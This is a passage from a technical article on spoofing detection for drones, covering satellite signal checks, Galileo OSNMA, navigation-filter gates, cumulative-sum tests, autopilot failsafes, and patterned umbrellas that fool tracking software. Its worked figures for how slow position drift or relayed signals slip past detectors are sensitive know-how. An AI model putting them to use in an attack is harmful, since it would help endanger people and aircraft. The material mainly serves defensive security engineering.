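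Every receiver already produces these numbers, so the check is easy to add. Zeng and colleagues describe drone flight experiments in which a method that combined the ratio with the Doppler shift (the change in frequency caused by motion) detected over 95 per cent of spoofing at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. At that rate, a check that ran once a second and raised the alarm on every positive result would give a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. The check can also miss a spoofer who matches the power of the real signals.

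### The shape of the correlation peak

When the receiver lines up its copy of a satellite's code with the incoming signal, the strength of the match forms a symmetrical peak around the correct timing. A false copy that arrives slightly earlier or later adds a second peak. While the two overlap, their sum is lopsided, and the receiver can detect this by comparing the match just before the peak with the match just after it:

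asymmetry = largest value of |R(τ) − R(−τ)|

R(τ) is the strength of the match when the receiver shifts its copy by a time τ from the peak. The receiver flags possible spoofing when the asymmetry exceeds a threshold or R(τ) falls at an unusual rate away from the peak.

Reflections from buildings also distort the peak, so this check is less reliable in cities. Researchers often test it on the Texas Spoofing Test Battery, a set of recorded attacks. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, one method that Zeng and colleagues review detected 87 per cent of the spoofing but was affected by reflections. Another compared distortion across satellites to tell reflections from spoofing, and detected 95 per cent in one of the recorded scenarios.

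Detecting a false signal by the distortion it causes in the correlation peak requires a receiver that makes its correlation measurements available, which many cheap ones do not. The distortion lasts only while the true and false peaks overlap. For the civil GPS code, they separate once the false distance is off by a few hundred metres, and the receiver then follows an undistorted false peak. An attacker who jams the receiver first may avoid the overlap altogether, because the receiver can then lock straight onto the false signal. A receiver that keeps looking for a second peak can still find the real one, unless the false signal is strong enough to mask it.

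### Clock jumps

A receiver solves for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. A delay that affects all satellite signals equally changes only the calculated clock error. Rebroadcast signals always have such a delay because they take a detour through the attacker's equipment. If the detour adds 600 metres, the receiver's clock appears to jump by two microseconds when the receiver switches to the false signals.

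The check compares each new clock error with the error predicted from the clock's recent rate. It uses numbers the receiver has already computed, and Zeng and colleagues think it needs few resources and is effective, especially for drones that depend heavily on satellite navigation.

A satellite outage makes checking for jumps in the receiver's clock less effective. If the clock's rate is known to one part in 100 million, the clock could be off by 0.6 microseconds after a minute without satellites. A signal travels 180 metres in that time, and any smaller jump would look normal. A spoofer who generates signals rather than rebroadcasting them can also avoid detection by sending them slightly early, which cancels the delay that would make the clock jump, or by shifting the clock so slowly that the change looks like ordinary drift.

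### Consistency among the distances

The receiver turns each arrival time into a pseudorange, which is the distance to the satellite plus the effect of the receiver's clock error. Four pseudoranges are enough to compute a position, so a receiver with eight can test whether one position fits them all. If a single pseudorange is 100 metres out, it won't be consistent with the others. This test, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), was developed to find faulty satellites and needs only software.

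A receiver can also detect a spoofer who has replaced only some of the satellite signals by checking whether the signals agree with each other. For example, a drone that uses both GPS and Galileo may compute a different position from each system. But a competent spoofer sends a complete set of signals calculated for one false position, and the resulting pseudoranges agree with each other as well as real ones do. Some spoofers imitate several satellite systems at once.

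Comparing pseudoranges between two receivers can reveal more, but a small drone has little room for this. In tests cited by Zeng and colleagues, the method worked when the receivers were at least 20 metres apart. At shorter distances, the receivers have to compare the phase of the radio wave, which is much more precise but requires strict synchronisation.

### Direction of arrival

Real satellite signals arrive from all over the sky, while a lone spoofer's signals all arrive from one place, often near the horizon. A receiver with two antennas can detect the difference by comparing each signal's phase at both. The main civil GPS signal has a wavelength of 19 centimetres, so if the antennas are 9.5 centimetres apart, a wave travelling along the line between them reaches the second antenna half a cycle after the first. A wave arriving at right angles to that line reaches both at once. The phase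 difference therefore varies among genuine satellites but is the same for every signal from a single spoofer.

With more antennas, the receiver can estimate each signal's direction and combine the antennas' outputs to cancel signals from the attacker's direction, so the array can defend against interference as well as detect it. But a conventional array needs more antennas than the number of signals it handles, and a square of four at half-wavelength spacing is already about ten centimetres wide, not counting the antennas' own size. Zeng and colleagues describe a cheaper scheme with three antennas in a row, and point out that many industrial drones already carry two antennas for precise positioning. Using that pair against interference is promising, but designers would first have to deal with phase distortion in the signals.

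A drone can detect ground-based jammers without an antenna array. The survey describes one design that compares an ordinary antenna with a second one that points downwards and picks up only signals from the ground. Extra power in the downward antenna reveals the jammer but gives only its rough direction.

The most capable attack on this check places a separate transmitter for each satellite in the direction from which that satellite's signal should come, so the antennas would detect nothing unusual. This takes several synchronised transmitters in the air, which is far beyond a hobbyist's abilities.

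### Choosing checks for a particular drone

Zeng and colleagues compare the methods within a drone's limits on weight, power and cost. They also include the transmitter's "fingerprint", the small imperfections its electronics leave in the signal.

| Check | Extra hardware | Computing load | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier gain | None | Minimal | False alarms from natural changes in power |
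| Signal-to-noise ratio and Doppler | None | Low | Ordinary manoeuvres can look like interference |
| Shape of the correlation peak | Access to the receiver's correlators | Considerable | False alarms from reflections |
| Transmitter fingerprint | High-quality signal samples | High | Unreliable when signals are weak |
| Clock and pseudorange consistency | None, or a second receiver | Low | Slower to raise the alarm |
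| Direction of arrival | Several antennas and radio channels | High | Weight, power and a limit on the number of signals |

For small consumer drones, the recommended checks use the receiver's existing outputs, perhaps with a simple trained classifier. A medium-sized drone can carry a small antenna array and compare its satellite-derived position with data from its other sensors. Fingerprinting is hard to justify on either type of drone. When applied after the receiver has matched the code, it needs a signal-to-noise ratio above 45 dB-Hz, which a small antenna may not reach even under open sky.

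The survey's detection percentages are a poor basis for ranking the methods because they come from different recordings and simulations, with false alarm rates from under 1 to 10 per cent or more. A method can look better only because its test was easier. A safer approach is to choose checks that fail for different reasons. Checking gain, signal-to-noise ratio and clock error together takes almost no resources, and a spoofer has to match the real signals in power and time to get past all three.

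### How Galileo proves its data with a late key

Galileo, the European satellite system, does offer evidence of origin. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) protects the navigation message, which contains the satellites' orbits and clock corrections. A shared secret key like MAVLink's wouldn't work for a public broadcast, because anyone who took the key out of one receiver could forge messages for all of them. Galileo instead keeps each key secret until it is no longer useful to a forger:

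1. In one 30-second block, a satellite broadcasts short codes called tags. Galileo has computed them from the navigation data and a key that it has not yet released.
2. The receiver stores the data and the tags, which it cannot check yet.
3. In the next block, the satellite broadcasts the key.
4. The receiver uses the key to recompute the tags. If they match, whoever made them had the key before its release, and only Galileo did.

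The receiver also has to know that the key is genuine. Galileo creates a long chain of keys in advance, hashing each key to make the next, and releases them in reverse order. Hashing a newly released key therefore gives the one released before it, but nobody can reverse the hash to work out the key that will be released next. A digital signature protects the first key released, and the receiver checks that signature with a public key that the operator can download before the flight.

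This authentication works only if the receiver knows roughly what time it is. Once a key is public, anyone can make valid tags with it, so the receiver has to reject data that arrive too late. Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, says the receiver needs a time source outside the satellite signal, accurate to within 30 to 300 seconds. A drone with a battery-backed clock or a trusted network connection can easily meet this requirement. A drone that sets its clock from the signals it is trying to check has a serious weakness, and *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) examines attacks that exploit it.

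OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that several manufacturers have built it into their receivers, and that since December 2025 all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must have a tachograph that supports it. The service is due to cover GPS navigation data later.

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) states that OSNMA authenticates data but not distances, and does not work in real time. A drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 450 metres during the 30-second wait for a key. The document also restricts the service to uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified or legally approved systems complement it, and there are no plans to certify receivers. A drone that flies over people can use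 OSNMA as one source of evidence, but its operator cannot base the safety case on it.

### Why rebroadcast signals still pass

A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals, which an attacker can change without altering the messages. If the attacker collects genuine signals with one antenna and rebroadcasts them from another, every authentication tag remains valid. The drone's receiver then computes the collecting antenna's position instead of its own, and the extra delay appears as clock error.

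In *OSNMA*, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy of the receiver maker Hexagon describe driving a test vehicle with one of the company's receivers at Jammertest 2023, a Norwegian trial in which organisers broadcast real interference. OSNMA detected the attack whenever the organisers forged the navigation message or the authentication data. In a rebroadcast test, strong jamming first made the receiver lose the satellites, and it then locked onto the rebroadcast signals. OSNMA reported the messages as authentic even though the position was false.

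OSNMA gave the correct result for what it checks, so an operator should not read "authenticated" on the screen as "position confirmed". The clock check is more likely to work here, as long as the receiver was tracking real signals beforehand or has another source of time. An antenna array would also detect that all the signals come from one direction.

A receiver may be unable to authenticate satellite data even when there is no spoofing. In Calgary, Pirsiavash and colleagues could authenticate the data 99.87 per cent of the time from a rooftop and 97 to 98 per cent of the time on ordinary urban streets. Among tall buildings downtown, this fell below 79 per cent because the receiver missed parts of the message. A drone that treated each gap as an attack would raise frequent false alarms there.

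Galileo's next step is to authenticate the ranging signal itself. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, internal tests began on 3 December 2025, and the plan was to encrypt one signal component on all but three satellites during 2026. Users will download encrypted pieces of the code in advance and unlock them with OSNMA keys released later. This will make the signal much harder for an attacker to generate. An attacker could still relay the real signal, because a relay passes on the encrypted code unchanged. *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (2022) covers such attacks on authenticated signals.

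### Two receivers on one drone

Many drones carry a second satellite receiver as a backup, and the autopilot can compare the two. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a check, introduced in version 1.18, that detects when the receivers' positions differ by more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically, after allowing for the distance between the antennas. In flight, the disagreement must last two seconds before PX4 responds. By default, PX4 only warns the operator. It returns, lands or ends the flight only if the operator has selected that action and set PX4 to require two receivers.

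The check is useful when one receiver fails, or when a spoofer captures one before the other. It is unlikely to help once a single transmitter has captured both, because both antennas then receive the same signals for one false position. The signals reach one antenna a few nanoseconds after the other, but the delay is the same for every satellite, so it affects only that receiver's clock error. Both receivers therefore compute almost the same position.

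Under this attack, two antennas mounted one metre apart give almost the same position, which is a sign that the signals are false. PX4 corrects for the mounting positions, so the corrected positions disagree by one metre, well inside the 5-metre limit. Lowering the limit to half a metre would cause constant false alarms with ordinary receivers, because their normal errors are larger than that. Receivers that compare the phase of the radio wave can measure the separation to about a centimetre, so a sudden drop from one metre to zero is strong evidence of a single transmitter.

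Using two different receivers may also help. If one uses only GPS and the other only Galileo, a spoofer has to imitate both systems to keep the receivers in agreement.

### Groups of drones

Drones flying in formation have more antennas between them than a single drone, and these are much further apart. In many proposed defences, each drone measures its distance to its neighbours by radio and compares it with the distance calculated from their satellite positions. If a spoofer shifts one drone's reported position, the two distances no longer match.

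If a spoofer shifts the satellite positions of all the drones in a group equally, those positions still agree with the distances the drones measure between each other by radio. For example, if two drones are 0 and 30 metres east of a marker and spoofing adds 10 metres to both positions, they report 10 and 40 metres. The difference is still 30 metres, which matches the radio measurement. The shift cancels out of every comparison between drones, so more accurate ranging or a better algorithm cannot recover it from those comparisons.

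In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) rebuilt a published group defence in simulation and slowly shifted every drone's satellite position by the same amount. The defence flagged 1.7 per cent of cases, below its 5 per cent false alarm rate. A simpler distance check did little better than guessing. Monitoring each drone's own navigation filter detected the shift, but that alarm does not show where the drones really are.

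For that, some of the drones need an outside reference, such as a fixed radio beacon or a camera that recognises landmarks. In the simulations, spoofing shifted the satellite-based positions by about 10 metres, and a group with such references recovered the positions of the drones that had none with a median error of 0.39 metres. The reference must be steady. If it can drift by 1 centimetre per second, the test reliably detects an attack that begins a quarter of the way through the flight only if the attack shifts the position faster than about 4 centimetres per second.

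A real attacker can hardly produce a perfectly equal shift, because that would take transmitters as far away as satellites. This gives the group another way to detect spoofing. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax in Pseudorange and Doppler*, use the fact that radio waves spread out like ripples on a pond. Near the source the ripples are visibly curved, and far away they look straight. A curved wave reaches the outer drones slightly later than a straight one would, by an extra distance of

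q² / 2d

where q is the drone's distance from the centre of the group, measured across the direction of the signal, and d is the distance to the transmitter. For a drone 45 metres from the centre and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, this comes to 20 centimetres. For a real satellite it is less than a millimetre. The attacker can delay the whole signal, but the delay is the same for every drone and leaves the curve as it was.

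Twenty centimetres is less than the error of a single pseudorange, which Park and Yoo set at 30 centimetres. Their test therefore combines readings from all drones and satellites over ten seconds. It removes everything that could come from the receivers' clocks or the attacker's delays, then checks whether the remainder matches the pattern a nearby source would produce.

Doppler measurements provide more evidence when the group turns. The outer drones then move at different velocities from the inner ones and receive a nearby transmitter's signal at slightly different angles, which changes their Doppler readings by up to a few centimetres per second. This effect disappears in straight flight if the transmitters fly along with the group.

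The simulation used a group of 16 drones in a square 90 metres wide, real GPS orbits, and a separate transmitter for each satellite. The researchers set the false alarm rate at one in 512 ten-second windows, or about one every 85 minutes.

| Transmitters 5 km away | Windows in which the test detected spoofing |
|---|---|
| Straight flight | 13–60% |
| Turn of 5° per second, ordinary Doppler | 47–86% |
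| Turn of 5° per second, precise Doppler | 100% |

An earlier defence, which compares the drones' positions with their known spacing, caught at most 5 per cent on the same data, and running RAIM on each drone caught at most 7 per cent. Detection improves quickly as the group gets wider. When a group 90 metres wide flies straight, the attacker can escape the test more than half the time by keeping the transmitters 3.4 to 5.6 kilometres away, depending on the satellites' positions. For a group 300 metres wide, that distance grows to between 42 and 65 kilometres.

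A single transmitter is easy to detect, and the test detected it every time at 5 kilometres. The drones would also all report nearly the same position, for the same reason that two receivers on one drone do. Citing other work, Park and Yoo state in their earlier paper that one spoofer can shift up to nine receivers without changing their formation. That seems inconsistent with the later paper, and it cannot be true if one antenna sends the same set of signals to every drone.

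The results for straight flight depend on the assumption that each receiver's errors change randomly from one second to the next. When Park and Yoo let the errors persist for two seconds or more, detection in straight flight fell to between 0 and 12 per cent, while detection during a turn with precise Doppler stayed at 100 per cent. Turning is therefore a good way to check for suspected spoofing, if the group has room. The simulations also left out reflections and the inner workings of the receivers, and nobody has yet tried the method on real drones.

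A lone delivery drone can't use this test because its antennas are too close together. Across antennas a metre apart, the wavefront from a transmitter 5 kilometres away curves by only a few hundredths of a millimetre. A group of drones can use the test to detect a nearby transmitter, but they need another source of position to find out how far off course they are.

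## Comparing the reported position with the drone's own motion

A relayed satellite signal can pass every authentication check and still give a false position. The autopilot can also catch it by comparing the reported position with the drone's own motion measurements. If the receiver's position jumps 20 metres east in a fifth of a second and the accelerometers register nothing, one of them is wrong. The navigation filter makes this comparison with every satellite reading, and the same data allow slower but more sensitive tests.

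### The innovation test

Along one axis, say east, the innovation is

ν = z − x

where z is the position from the receiver and x is the position the filter predicted for that moment. If the errors in the two numbers are independent, the innovation has an expected spread (standard deviation) of

σ = √(σᵣ² + σₚ²)

where σᵣ is the typical error of the receiver and σₚ that of the prediction. The filter compares the innovation with its gate, which is a chosen number g of standard deviations:

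test ratio = |ν| / (g × σ)

The filter rejects the reading if the ratio is above 1. With a receiver error of 1.5 metres and a prediction error of 0.8 metres, the spread is √(2.25 + 0.64) = 1.7 metres, so a five-sigma gate extends 8.5 metres on each side. A jump of 20 metres gives a ratio of 20/8.5, or about 2.4, so the filter ignores it.

A wide gate reduces the number of genuine readings rejected. If the errors are Gaussian (following the usual bell curve), a genuine reading falls outside three standard deviations once in 370 times, or about every 74 seconds at five readings a second, but outside five only about once in 97 hours. Reflections off buildings produce large errors much more often than a bell curve would, which is another reason for a wide gate. PX4's source code sets the gate for height at five standard deviations. ArduPilot's *Complete Parameter List* expresses gates as percentages,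 so 500 means five standard deviations, and warns that a smaller gate rejects more good readings while a larger one accepts more bad ones.

A filter can also test several measurements together:

s = yᵀ S⁻¹ y

Here y is the column of innovations, yᵀ is y written as a row, and S⁻¹ is the inverse of the table of their expected variances and correlations. For a single axis, s reduces to ν²/σ². If there is no interference and the errors are Gaussian, s follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measurements, so the designer can look up the threshold for any false alarm rate. At one reading a second, a false alarm probability of one in 100,000 per reading gives about 0.86 false alarms a day.

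The gate's reliability depends on the accuracy of the error estimates it uses. Vibration corrupts accelerometer readings, and one remedy in PX4's guide is to raise the noise the filter expects from its inertial sensors. According to the guide, this also makes the filter more vulnerable to GPS glitches. A badly mounted autopilot can therefore have weaker protection against spoofing.

### Why a slow drift passes

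Suppose the false position drifts east at 0.3 metres per second. At five readings a second, each reading is only 6 centimetres further off than the last. The filter moves its estimate towards each reading by a fixed share of the innovation, which in this example is

K = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σᵣ²) = 0.64 / 2.89 = 0.22

The estimate falls further behind the false position until 22 per cent of the innovation equals 6 centimetres. The innovation therefore settles at about 27 centimetres, or 3 per cent of the gate, and the noise hides it. After five minutes the drone is 90 metres from where it should be, and the drift has not caused the filter to reject any readings. A real filter also adjusts its velocity estimate, which usually makes the lag even smaller.

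Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, found the same weakness in PX4's real filter software. They ran it in a flight simulator and fed it a false position that drifted at about 1 metre per second for 35 seconds, and the test ratio stayed below 1 throughout. In a separate simulation, a false position drifting no faster than that was enough to make a drone with learned obstacle avoidance hit an obstacle 100 metres away. They did not combine the two simulations or transmit any radio signals, and they assumed the attacker could track the drone's true position from outside.

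PX4 would have detected either drift on the launch pad. Before it starts using satellite positions, it checks over ten seconds that the stationary drone's reported position is drifting by less than 0.1 metres per second. In flight, it has no fixed point to compare the reported position with.

### Adding up small disagreements

A drift too small to notice in one reading still shifts every reading in the same direction, and the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds up these shifts. The test needs a second source of velocity that the false signal does not affect, such as optical flow. In optical flow, a downward camera measures how fast the ground moves across the picture, and multiplying this by the drone's height gives its speed. PX4 uses optical flow only if it also has a valid height from a rangefinder and the picture is good enough. The test should use the camera's speed rather than the filter's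 velocity, which may already have followed the false signal.

For each new reading, the test updates a running total C:

new C = the larger of 0 and (old C + d − a)

Here d is the receiver's velocity minus the camera's along one axis, and a is an allowance for ordinary error. The test raises the alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. All four quantities are in metres per second. Without spoofing, d averages zero, so subtracting the allowance pulls C back towards zero. With a drift of 0.3 and an allowance of 0.15, C rises by an average of 0.15 per reading.

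If d has a noise of 0.5 metres per second and there are five readings a second, detection with a threshold of 5 takes about 33 readings, or 7 seconds. By then the drone has moved 2 metres instead of 90, but noise alone causes a false alarm about every 15 minutes. With a threshold of 10, detection takes about 13 seconds and the drone moves 4 metres, but false alarms come only about every 100 hours. Doubling the threshold therefore about doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 400 times rarer, because a false alarm needs a long run of noise in one direction, and the probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length. There is little reason to choose the lower threshold here.

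That interval covers one direction along one axis. To watch both horizontal axes in both directions, the drone has to run four sums, so with a threshold of 10 it would have a false alarm about every 25 hours. Slower drifts take longer to detect. The table uses a standard approximation for a single sum with the same threshold.

| Speed of the false drift | Average time to the alarm | Distance moved by then |
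|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 5 s | 3 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 13 s | 4 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 32 s | 6 m |
| 0.15 m/s | 90 s | 13 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 11 min | 64 m |
| 0.05 m/s | 3.3 h | 590 m |

If the drift is slower than the allowance, the alarm depends on a chance run of noise to trigger it, and most delivery flights would end before that happened.

All these figures assume Gaussian noise that averages zero and is independent from one reading to the next. Real errors often persist for several seconds, which makes false alarms more frequent. A constant error is worse because, if the height is 2 per cent too large, a drone cruising at 15 metres per second gets a camera speed that is 0.3 metres per second too high, which equals the drift in the example. The figures therefore suit a hovering or slow drone. For cruising flight, the designer has to increase the allowance with speed and set the threshold from logs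 of ordinary flights.

The alarm also leaves open which sensor is wrong. Over a river, the camera may be measuring the movement of the water.

### Watching over several time spans

A drone flying too high for optical flow can still add up its innovations over time, using the inertial sensors as the reference, but it is hard to choose how far back the sum should go. In *Detecting Slowly Accumulating Faults Using a Bank of Cumulative Innovations Monitors*, Quartararo and Langel (2022) compared three methods in simulation: testing each reading alone, summing the normalised innovations since the start of the flight, and running the single-reading test alongside 60 sums that covered the last 10 seconds, 20 seconds and so on up to ten minutes.

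Their simulated aircraft flew at 100 metres per second. After 20 minutes, the satellite signals began to give a false height that drifted from the true height, slowly at first and then faster. The team ran each case 100 times, with two grades of inertial sensor.

| Inertial sensors | False height after 10 minutes | Single reading | Sum since start | Bank of sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical grade | 1,000 m | 0% | 0% | 1% |
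| Tactical grade | 1,500 m | 2% | 7% | 100% |
| Aviation grade (better) | 250 m | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Aviation grade (better) | 750 m | 19% | 48% | 100% |

Each percentage is the peak share of runs in which that test was signalling an alarm at the same moment. In the 750-metre case, the bank reached 99 per cent after 62 seconds, when the height was off by only 8 metres.

The sum since the start does worse because it already contains 20 minutes of ordinary noise when the attack begins. It is also very sensitive to the assumed variance. In an example by Quartararo and Langel, assuming a variance 4 per cent too small eventually makes false alarms a hundred times more frequent, and assuming one 4 per cent too large makes the test far less sensitive. The gate can cause an error of this size. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026)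 cites a proof that the innovations a gate accepts vary less than the filter's formula predicts. With a three-sigma gate and Gaussian errors, their variance is about 3 per cent smaller.

For some of the faults, the chance of detection rose for about 100 seconds and then fell again, because the filter kept using the false readings and its predictions came to match them. Small innovations after an alarm are therefore no evidence that the attack has ended, and the autopilot should not cancel the alarm because of them alone.

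Sensor quality seems to limit how small a false acceleration the bank can detect. A steady false acceleration of 0.006 metres per second squared produces a false height of about 1,000 metres after ten minutes, but it is smaller than the tactical accelerometers' own bias of about 0.01. With the better sensors, which have a bias of about 0.001, the bank detected a false acceleration of 0.003 every time but usually missed one of 0.0014. Small drones carry much poorer sensors. The accelerometer in the first section, for example, has an error of 0.05, although the filter estimates and removes part of such a bias in flight.

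### When the readings stay inconsistent

For a second or two, the autopilot can reasonably reject a satellite position that disagrees with its own estimate. If the disagreement continues, it has to determine whether the receiver or the estimate is wrong. A bad compass can throw off the estimate while the satellite positions remain correct, and if the filter kept rejecting them, the drone would fly further and further off course.

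According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, if the GPS readings disagree with the filter's own estimate for long enough, usually about 7 seconds, the filter resets its position and velocity to the GPS values. This corrects an estimate that has drifted, but it also means that a spoofer whose 20-metre jump is initially rejected by the gate may succeed by continuing to transmit.

A setting called the glitch radius controls how uncertain the position may become before the reset. A larger radius lets the filter ignore bigger glitches, but also lets compass and inertial errors grow larger before GPS corrects them. If the operator sets the radius to zero, the filter cuts a large innovation down to the size of the gate and uses it instead of rejecting it. In the one-axis example with a three-sigma gate, a 20-metre jump would then pull the estimate about 15 metres towards the false position in less than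 three seconds. For a zero radius, ArduPilot recommends a gate of no more than three standard deviations and acknowledges that this setting makes the filter more susceptible to glitches.

ArduPilot's failsafe often acts before the reset does. It triggers when two of three test values, for compass, position and velocity, stay above a limit for one second. By default, it then makes a drone in an automatic mode land. ArduPilot's documentation includes a log from a real flight in which interference, probably from a radio tower, corrupted the GPS position and velocity. The drone switched to landing soon after the position and velocity test values both passed 0.8. Lowering the limit to 0.6 makes the failsafe respond faster but can cause a landing during a hard manoeuvre.

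*EKF3*, a post on ArduPilot's forum, describes a drone that was flying steadily on visual odometry (motion estimated from camera images) during a GPS outage. When GPS came back with a position about 300 metres off, the filter appeared to reset to that position, and the drone lost stability. This is one user's account, and the user was feeding the camera data in as though it came from a GPS receiver, which may have contributed.

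PX4 offers a choice between two modes. Automatic mode, the default, assumes that satellite navigation is generally reliable and will recover. Dead-reckoning mode assumes that it may be lost permanently.

| Situation | Automatic mode | Dead-reckoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positions stay inconsistent; optical flow or airspeed works | Resets to the satellite position | Stops using satellite data and keeps its own estimate |
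| The same, but another position source works | Does not reset horizontally | Does not reset horizontally |
| The same, with only inertial sensors left | Resets to the satellite position | May reset to the satellite position |
| True satellite positions return after the estimate has drifted far | Resets and corrects the error | Treats the true positions as faulty |

The top row matters most for a delivery drone with a flow camera. Optical flow measures velocity, not position, so in the default mode it does not prevent a reset to a false position. The bottom row shows the drawback of the stricter dead-reckoning mode. That mode also stops using all satellite data if either the height or the horizontal position fails its check, and only the check that failed can restore it.

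Neither mode helps if the signals are already false when the drone starts up, because the filter has nothing to compare them with. The operator has to notice that the map shows the drone in the wrong place. PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)* states that dead-reckoning mode is experimental in version 1.17, has had limited real-world testing, and requires a reliable satellite signal before take-off.

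Adding hardware does not necessarily close these gaps. PX4 can run several filters at once with different inertial sensors and compasses, which exposes a faulty sensor, but a false satellite position reaches every filter. If the drone has two satellite receivers, PX4 uses one at a time and resets the filter's horizontal position to the new receiver's when it switches. An operator relying on a second receiver should therefore test what happens when the first fails and the second gives a wrong position.

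A more careful rule would allow a reset only when other evidence supports it. If the receiver's gain and clock look normal and optical flow agrees with the satellite velocity, drift in the drone's estimate is a more likely explanation than interference. Otherwise, the drone is safer keeping its own estimate for as long as its remaining sensors can support it.

### Flight models and pictures of the ground

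Researchers have also tried checking sensor readings against a model of how the aircraft should respond to its motors. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes control invariants, a method from 2018. Its equations predict what the vehicle will do next from its physical properties, its control software and the laws of motion. A check added to the autopilot's program compares this prediction with the measured state during flight. For example, a multicopter that leans 5 degrees to the east should begin to accelerate east at about 0.9 metres per second squared, so if the sensors show no acceleration, something is wrong. In 2020, Quinonez and colleagues used the same approach in SAVIOR, a system built on what they called robust physical invariants.

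Such models are good at detecting sudden mismatches between the reported position and the drone's motion, but a slow, steady drift produces very little mismatch. A drone that a spoofer is pulling through still air at 0.3 metres per second tilts exactly as it would when hovering in a breeze of 0.3 metres per second. Without a view of the ground, the model cannot distinguish the two, and a filter that estimates wind may register the drift as slightly more wind.

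DeepSIM compares pictures from the drone with stored satellite images, according to *GNSS/GPS Spoofing and Jamming Identification Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2025). If the receiver places the drone over a car park but the camera shows a row of houses, the position is suspect, however slowly the error built up. The method depends on ground that looks distinctive and still resembles the stored picture, so darkness, snow, open water or a large uniform field can defeat it. Sharifi and colleagues list the need for distinctive features as a general drawback of checking satellite positions with cameras.

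No single detector has clearly replaced these since 2025. Newer work concentrates on slow drift, which the older methods detect least well. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) looks for early changes in the behavior of the whole control system, not just in the innovations.

*Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) studies drones that use reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to keep clear of one another. Their software estimates how well each possible action will turn out. After every step, the detector calculates the probability that the pattern of these estimates has recently changed. It detected gradual spoofing that detectors working on the sensor readings missed. An ordinary autopilot doesn't produce such estimates, so the method can't be applied to one.

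### How far an undetected attacker can go

An attacker who stays below every threshold can still move the drone, but each test limits how far. The limits below are for the worst case, an attacker who knows the drone's true position and settings.

A gate limits speed and not distance. In the one-axis example, the false position can drift at up to

gate × K × readings per second = 8.5 × 0.22 × 5 ≈ 9 metres per second

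before the innovation reaches the gate, if noise and the separate velocity check are left out. That is loose enough to allow almost any gradual attack, and the total error has no limit at all.

The cumulative sum is much stricter. If the total never exceeds the threshold, then apart from noise the distance cannot exceed

threshold × time between readings + allowance × elapsed time

With a threshold of 10, this limit is 2 metres plus 0.15 metres for every second, or 47 metres after five minutes. The covert attack described earlier, which built up 157 metres of error in 100 seconds, would far exceed the 17-metre limit for that time. But the error can grow for as long as the flight lasts, and any constant error in the camera's speed adds to it.

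When inertial sensors are the only reference, the limit grows with the square of the time, because an undetected false acceleration builds up speed as well as distance. Inertial sensors are therefore useful for about a minute but give poor protection over a long flight.

Only a reference to a known place can stop the error from growing. If matching the camera picture to a map reliably exposes any error of more than 20 metres, an attacker can't shift the reported position further than that without being detected, however long the flight lasts. With the cumulative sum running between matches, an operator who can tolerate 20 metres of additional error needs a good match about every two minutes.

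## Detecting interference with cameras and motion sensors

The tests in the last section compare satellite positions with readings from a camera or the inertial sensors, so they work only while those readings are accurate. An outsider can corrupt these readings too, and can redirect or crash a drone whose command link and satellite signals are healthy. If a picture causes the mission computer to make a wrong request, the autopilot still carries it out, and the drone flies to the wrong place while its reported position stays correct and its innovations stay small.

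### Umbrellas that draw a drone closer

Tracking software draws a box around the person it is following. The height of the box is inversely proportional to the distance, so many drones hold their distance by flying forward when the box shrinks and back when it grows. Suppose the box is 100 pixels tall at 12 metres. If something halves its height to 50 pixels, the drone responds as though the person were 24 metres away. If the halving continues, the drone flies forward until it is 6 metres from the person, where the box is 100 pixels tall again.

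In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) caused this error with patterned umbrellas. When the person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the tracker locks onto a small part of the pattern. The team first designed patterns against four tracking models whose workings they knew. For safety, they carried the test drone by hand, moving it forward until the box regained its original size. Patterns that shrank the box further as the drone approached brought the drone within half a metre in every run, and simpler patterns never did.

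They then flew three commercial drones without knowing how their tracking software worked, with ten flights for each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Drawn within 9 m (net-gun range) | Drawn within 6 m (range of a known attack on stereo cameras) | Drawn within 0.5 m (collision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already inside | Already inside | 6 of 10 |
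| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already inside | Already inside | 8 of 10 |

The effect is real, but six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. Only one of the printed patterns, a simpler one that looks somewhat like a standing person, worked on the commercial drones. The others failed, which suggests that an umbrella needs a suitable pattern to work. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lightest drones lack a check on the tracker's state that the Mini 4 Pro has.

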